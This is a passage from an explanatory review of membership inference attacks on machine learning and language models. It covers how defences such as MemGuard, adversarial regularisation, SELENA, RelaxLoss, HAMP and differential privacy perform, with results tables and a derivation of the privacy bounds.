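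The same problem affects audio data. *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.938 for an attack on the speech dataset LibriSpeech. A classifier that used only the sound of the recordings and never queried the model reached 0.998. The attack's high score is therefore not evidence that the model memorised anything.

*OLMo-Detect* (2026) shows that the shift can raise or lower an attack's results, so subtracting a fixed amount would not correct for it. On one collection of mathematical web pages, the shift raised the AUC of an attack based on perplexity by 0.29. Perplexity is the exponential of the average token loss, so this attack ranks texts exactly as the loss attack does. On the same pages, the shift lowered the AUC by 0.31 for an attack that divides the loss by the compressed size of the text. For eight of the ten attacks based on token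 probabilities, the AUC changed by at least 0.20 on at least one kind of text.

### Fine-tuning on a small data set

A company or hospital that wants a language model often fine-tunes a pretrained one, which means training it further on a much smaller collection of the organization's own texts. Fine-tuning brings back the conditions under which attacks on classifiers work well, since training may repeat each of a few thousand texts several times. These texts are also more likely to be private than web pages are.

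Fine-tuning also makes calibration easier. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes an attack on fine-tuned models that uses a reference model with general language ability that wasn't trained on the private texts, so the attacker doesn't have to pretrain dozens of models.

*JUMP* (2026) measured how the leak grows with repeated exposure in diffusion language models. These models fill in hidden tokens instead of predicting text strictly from left to right, so the loss measures how well they reconstruct those tokens. The table compares the results of the loss attack with those of the paper's own, more elaborate attack, averaged over six kinds of text.

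| Passes over the fine-tuning data | AUC, loss attack | AUC, JUMP | JUMP's recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.502 | 0.526 | 1.3% |
| Two | 0.506 | 0.732 | 9.4% |
| Up to four | 0.527 | 0.902 | 46.6% |

After one pass over the training data, the average loss was 2.427 on members and 2.443 on non-members, and neither JUMP nor the loss attack did much better than guessing. With up to four passes, JUMP found almost half of the members at a false positive rate of 1%, while the loss attack had an AUC of only 0.527. A developer who tested this model only with a loss threshold would have wrongly concluded that it leaked almost nothing.

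## What removes the signal the attack uses?

Both simple attacks rely on the model doing better on members than on non-members. A defender can disguise this difference in the outputs, reduce it during training, or train with a method that mathematically limits what any attack can reveal.

### Disguising the probabilities

MemGuard, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2019, leaves the trained model alone and alters its probabilities before users see them. As Song and Mittal describe it, the defence works as follows:

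1. The defender trains an attack classifier, which scores a model's output from 0 (non-member) to 1 (member).
2. For each query, the defender looks for the smallest change to the probabilities that moves this score to 0.5, where the classifier can't decide.
3. The altered probabilities must still add up to 1, none may be negative, and the same label must stay on top.

Suppose the kidney clinic's model gives a patient's three labels probabilities of 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01, and MemGuard changes them to 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15. If the first label is the true one, the cross-entropy rises from 0.04 to 0.60, and a loss threshold may no longer flag the patient. But MemGuard never changes the top label, so the model's accuracy doesn't change and the correctness attack works as well as before, still flagging this patient.

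Jia and colleagues reported that MemGuard made neural-network attacks no more accurate than guessing. Song and Mittal trained the same kinds of model and tried simpler attacks. The table shows attack accuracy in percent.

| Attack | Location, undefended | Location, MemGuard | Texas, undefended | Texas, MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-network attack (Jia and colleagues) | 81.1 | 50.1 | 74.0 | 50.3 |
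| Correctness attack | 68.7 | 68.7 | 74.2 | 74.2 |
| Confidence threshold for each class | 76.3 | 69.1 | 79.0 | 74.1 |

On the defended models, the confidence thresholds did about as well as the correctness attack, so MemGuard had removed nearly everything the probabilities reveal beyond the predicted label. The remaining signal was large because these models had accuracy gaps of 39 and 48 percentage points.

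The original tests missed this because they used only neural-network attacks, and four of the six attackers knew nothing about the defence. The other two knew that the probabilities would change but not how. One rounded the probabilities to one decimal place, and the other trained its classifier to resist small changes. Song and Mittal argue that a fair test should give the attacker full knowledge of the defence and let it practise on shadow models that use the defence.

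An attacker can also get around MemGuard by sending more queries. Tang, Mahloujifar and colleagues tested MemGuard on purchase data with 100 classes in *Mitigating Membership Inference Attacks by Self-Distillation Through a Novel Ensemble Architecture* (2021). It lowered the accuracy of the best single-query attack from 67.3% to 58.7%, but a label-only attack with many queries scored 65.8% with or without it. MemGuard is also slow because it solves an optimisation problem for every query. Answering 1,000 queries took almost 12 minutes, compared with less than a second for an ordinary network.

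HAMP, a later defence, trains the model to be less confident and then replaces its output probabilities with those for a random input, keeping only the original order of the labels. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) attacked HAMP with LiRA, which calibrates the evidence for each record. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 2.1% of members, while an attack that used only the predicted labels for 18 shifted and mirrored copies of each image found almost three times as many.

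### Would it help to keep the average training loss secret?

Withholding L_S costs a developer nothing, but it also achieves little, since an attacker can set the threshold on a shadow model instead.

Even an attacker with no shadow model can guess a threshold. Forough and Haddadi (2025), in *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense*, called a record a member if its loss was below 0.5. This rule was right 61.8% of the time on an undefended CIFAR-10 model. A classifier trained on a shadow model's outputs scored 63.9% on the same target.

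### Training against an attack classifier

Other defences change the model itself. In adversarial regularisation, which Nasr and colleagues proposed in 2018, the developer trains the target model and an attack classifier together. At each step, the classifier learns to tell training records from validation records. The developer then updates the target to predict well and to mislead the classifier, with an adjustable weight on the second goal.

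Nasr and colleagues reported attack accuracies of 51.6% on purchase data and 51.0% on Texas data. Song and Mittal achieved much higher accuracy with their attacks. They also compared the defended models with early stopping, which ends training before the model fits its training records too closely.

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Best simple attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase, undefended | 99.8 | 80.9 | 67.1 |
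| Purchase, adversarial regularisation | 92.7 | 76.6 | 59.5 |
| Purchase, early stopping | 92.9 | 76.4 | 59.2 |
| Texas, undefended | 81.0 | 52.3 | 67.8 |
| Texas, adversarial regularisation | 56.6 | 46.4 | 58.6 |
| Texas, early stopping | 59.3 | 47.9 | 59.5 |

On purchase data, early stopping gave almost the same test accuracy and protection as training the model against an attack classifier. On Texas data, the early-stopped model leaked slightly more but was 1.5 points more accurate. A developer could therefore have had most of the benefit from early stopping alone.

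MemGuard and adversarial regularisation both use a trained classifier as a stand-in for the attacker, and both looked nearly perfect in tests with similar classifiers. A defence tuned this way may defeat that kind of classifier but still leave differences between members and non-members that a simple threshold attack can use.

### Fitting the training data less closely

An older approach is L2 regularisation, a penalty for large parameters. Shokri and colleagues tested three strengths on their purchase network with 100 classes:

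| Weight of the penalty | Test accuracy | Accuracy of the shadow-model attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| 0.0001 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| 0.001 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

A moderate penalty improved both privacy and accuracy, because the network overfitted badly without one. Only the strongest penalty reduced the attack to close to random guessing, and it made the model slightly less accurate than with no penalty.

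SELENA, the defence that Tang and colleagues developed, tries to make the model treat members as if it had never seen them:

1. The developer trains 25 models on overlapping parts of the data, so that each record is missing from the training data of ten of them.
2. For each training record, the developer averages the probabilities given by those ten models.
3. The developer trains a final model to reproduce these averages instead of the original labels, and releases only this model.

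Releasing the 25 models as a group would be risky because an attacker could change a member slightly so that the system no longer recognised it, and then get answers from models trained on it. The final model avoids this because it answers every query the same way.

The next table gives Tang and colleagues' results in percent. The last column shows how well attacks did on an ordinary model whose training was stopped when its test accuracy was about the same as SELENA's.

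| Data set | Test accuracy, undefended | Test accuracy, SELENA | Best attack, undefended | Best attack, SELENA | Best attack, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 83.2 | 79.3 | 67.3 | 54.3 | 58.1 |
| Texas | 52.3 | 52.6 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 66.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.0 | 74.6 | 74.8 | 58.3 | 63.6 |

Unlike adversarial regularisation, SELENA clearly beat early stopping. It also weakened the correctness attack, because it reduced the gap between training and test accuracy to 3–6 points. But it needs much more computation, and training on CIFAR-100 with one processor took about 30 hours instead of two hours.

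*RelaxLoss* (Chen, Yu and Fritz, 2022) acts directly on the signal that the loss-threshold attack uses, by holding the training loss near a chosen target instead of letting it fall towards zero. The developer trains normally on each batch of records whose average loss is at or above the target. When a batch's average loss is below the target, the developer raises the loss on one pass through the data and, on the next, evens out the probabilities of the wrong labels so that none of them overtakes the true label.

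On a CIFAR-10 network, the loss attack's AUC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect separation) fell from 0.84 to 0.67 with a target loss of 0.5 and to 0.57 with a target of 1.0. A well-chosen target could also raise test accuracy, in one case from 70.5% to 73.8%.

Attackers again did much better when they knew about the defence. Across seven models, those who ignored RelaxLoss were right at most 50.7% of the time, while those who trained their shadow models with it were right between 53.8% and 84.2% of the time. The first group probably failed because an ordinary shadow model gives a threshold close to zero, and RelaxLoss keeps most members' losses well above that. The attacker then labels almost nobody a member and is right half the time. The highest accuracy was against a VGG network on CIFAR-100, where the defence lowered the best attack's accuracy only from 97.5% to 84.2%.

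### How the defences do in a recent comparison

Forough and Haddadi tested these defences and their own, DynaNoise, against an attack that uses a fixed loss threshold of 0.5. DynaNoise adds more noise to an output the more confident the model is. The table gives percentages for two image collections.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | CIFAR-10 loss attack | ImageNet-10 test accuracy | ImageNet-10 loss attack |
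|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.8 | 61.8 | 79.6 | 60.0 |
| MemGuard | 78.8 | 61.1 | 79.6 | 60.2 |
| Adversarial regularisation | 75.7 | 58.3 | 73.2 | 53.7 |
| RelaxLoss | 78.9 | 58.5 | 76.5 | 54.6 |
| SELENA | 76.7 | 51.7 | 68.0 | 50.1 |
| HAMP | 74.2 | 50.0 | 65.9 | 50.0 |
| DynaNoise | 78.1 | 52.2 | 79.6 | 59.4 |

MemGuard made almost no difference to the loss threshold attack. SELENA nearly defeated the attack on both collections, but on ImageNet-10 it lowered test accuracy by more than 11 points, a much larger drop than in Tang and colleagues' own tests.

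HAMP's perfect scores are weaker evidence of protection than they seem. With a fixed loss threshold of 0.5, the attack classifies a record as a member only if the model gives its true label a probability above 0.61. If HAMP pushes every probability below that, the attack classifies every record as a non-member and scores 50%, however much the model leaks. Forough and Haddadi trained their shadow models without the defences and ran no label-only attacks, so their comparison shows how the defences handle an attacker who hasn't adapted to them. They acknowledge that DynaNoise doesn't protect against label-only attacks, and that an attacker can average out its noise by repeating a query.

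### Protecting the most exposed records

Aerni and colleagues tested each defence on CIFAR-10 twice, because averages can obscure serious leaks. First they ran LiRA on 500 ordinary images. Then they replaced these with images that the defence was likely to protect badly, such as mislabelled ones, and adapted the attack to the defence where necessary. The table shows percentage recall at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

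| Defence | Test accuracy | Recall, ordinary images | Recall, exposed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 13.4 | 100.0 |
| HAMP | 88.3 | 2.1 | 28.5 |
| RelaxLoss | 88.9 | 2.2 | 74.1 |
| SELENA | 93.1 | 6.8 | 52.7 |

RelaxLoss and HAMP seem to protect ordinary images about equally well, but RelaxLoss exposes far more of the vulnerable ones. RelaxLoss holds the average loss near a target, which doesn't stop the model from memorising particular records.

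SELENA leaks through similar records. Suppose the training data contain a photograph of a bird wrongly labelled "airplane" and a nearly identical one labelled correctly. To get probabilities for the second photograph, SELENA uses models that did not train on it. But some of those models trained on the first and may label the second "airplane". The final model then learns the wrong label, which reveals that the mislabelled photograph was in the data.

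Some real records are just as vulnerable as the exposed artificial images. Using 20,000 undefended models, Aerni and colleagues measured LiRA's recall for each original CIFAR-10 image. It was 99.9% for the most exposed image, compared with about 4% over the whole collection.

### A limit that holds for every attack

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can influence the trained model. If a training method satisfies differential privacy with parameter epsilon (ε), then for two training sets that differ in one record, any given set of possible models is at most e^ε times as likely to result from one training set as from the other. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. For neural networks, developers usually use DP-SGD, a version of stochastic gradient descent that caps each record's influence on every training step and adds random noise.

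Yeom and colleagues proved that this limits every membership inference attack, whether it uses the loss or anything else. The argument compares a record's presence in the training set with its absence:

1. Take a member and replace it with a fresh record from the population. The original record is now a non-member, and the two training sets differ in only one record.
2. The attacker's answer depends on the record and the model. Since no set of models is more than e^ε times as likely with the record as without it, recall is at most e^ε times the false positive rate.
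3. Subtracting the false positive rate from both sides gives advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1) × false positive rate.
4. The false positive rate is at most 1, so

advantage ≤ e^ε − 1.

At ε = 0.1, the advantage can't exceed 0.105. But no attack can have an advantage above 1, and the bound reaches 1 at ε = ln 2 (about 0.69), so it is uninformative for any larger ε.

The last step makes the bound loose. An attacker with a false positive rate of 1 flags every non-member, and so can't have a positive advantage. A theorem by Jayaraman and colleagues gives a tighter result because it also applies the guarantee to the attacker's "non-member" answers. In its simplest form, it sets two limits:

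- advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1) × false positive rate
- advantage ≤ (1 − e^−ε) × (1 − false positive rate)

The first limit rises with the false positive rate and the second falls, so the largest possible advantage is where they meet. Setting them equal gives a false positive rate of 1 / (e^ε + 1), and substituting this into the first limit gives

advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1).

At ε = 1, the bound (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1) is 1.718 / 3.718, or about 0.46. DP-SGD's guarantee also allows a small probability δ that the e^ε limit fails. Jayaraman and colleagues' theorem accounts for δ, but Yeom and colleagues' bound does not. A δ of 0.00001 hardly changes the result.

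The guarantee also limits precision, because a flag can multiply the odds of membership by at most e^ε. The table shows the limits for each ε, ignoring δ.

| ε | Yeom and colleagues' bound on advantage | Tighter bound | Highest accuracy on a half-and-half test | Highest precision if 1 in 100 is a member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.24 | 62.2% | 1.6% |
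| 1 | no limit | 0.46 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 2 | no limit | 0.76 | 88.1% | 6.9% |
| 4 | no limit | 0.96 | 98.2% | 36% |
| 8 | no limit | 0.9993 | 99.97% | 97% |

At ε = 1, an attacker could still be right 73% of the time on a balanced test. But if one applicant in a hundred were a patient of the HIV clinic, no attack could raise the insurer's confidence in a flagged applicant above 2.7%. The same limit on the odds applies to the clinic's most unusual patient as well as to a typical one, which none of the other defences guarantees.

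### What the guarantee costs

Strong guarantees require a lot of noise, which makes models less accurate. Compared with no defence, training with ε = 4 lowered test accuracy in Tang and colleagues' experiments from 83.2% to 56.0% on the purchase data and from 52.3% to 39.1% on the Texas data. These are 2021 results with standard DP-SGD, and later training methods lose less accuracy. But Aerni and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it was still not possible to train a highly accurate CIFAR-10 model with an ε of 8 or less. Developers can preserve more accuracy if they first train on public data and use the private records only for fine-tuning.

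In practice, attacks are often much less accurate than the guarantee allows. The best single-query attack on Tang and colleagues' purchase model was right 52.8% of the time, although ε = 4 permits up to 98.2%. Part of this difference may come from weak attacks. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) warns that tests of such guarantees often rely on simple methods like loss thresholding.

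A developer can also use DP-SGD with so little noise that the formal guarantee becomes meaningless. Aerni and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, again measuring recall on the most exposed images at a false positive rate of 0.1%:

| Training | Test accuracy | Recall, exposed images |
|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD, more noise (ε above 3,000) | 88.3% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, less noise (ε above 100 million) | 91.1% | 9.5% |
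| DP-SGD, tuned for still higher accuracy | 91.9% | 63.2% |
| Undefended | 94.5% | 100.0% |

At about the same accuracy as HAMP and RelaxLoss, the first of these models exposed less than a tenth as many of the vulnerable images. The evidence for this protection comes only from the attacks that Aerni and colleagues tried, since an ε above 3,000 gives no meaningful guarantee. But raising test accuracy by less than one more point increased recall from 9.5% to 63.2%. Aerni and colleagues suspect that the last few points of accuracy depend on memorising rare images, which helps the model classify similar ones but also makes the memorised images easier to identify as training data.
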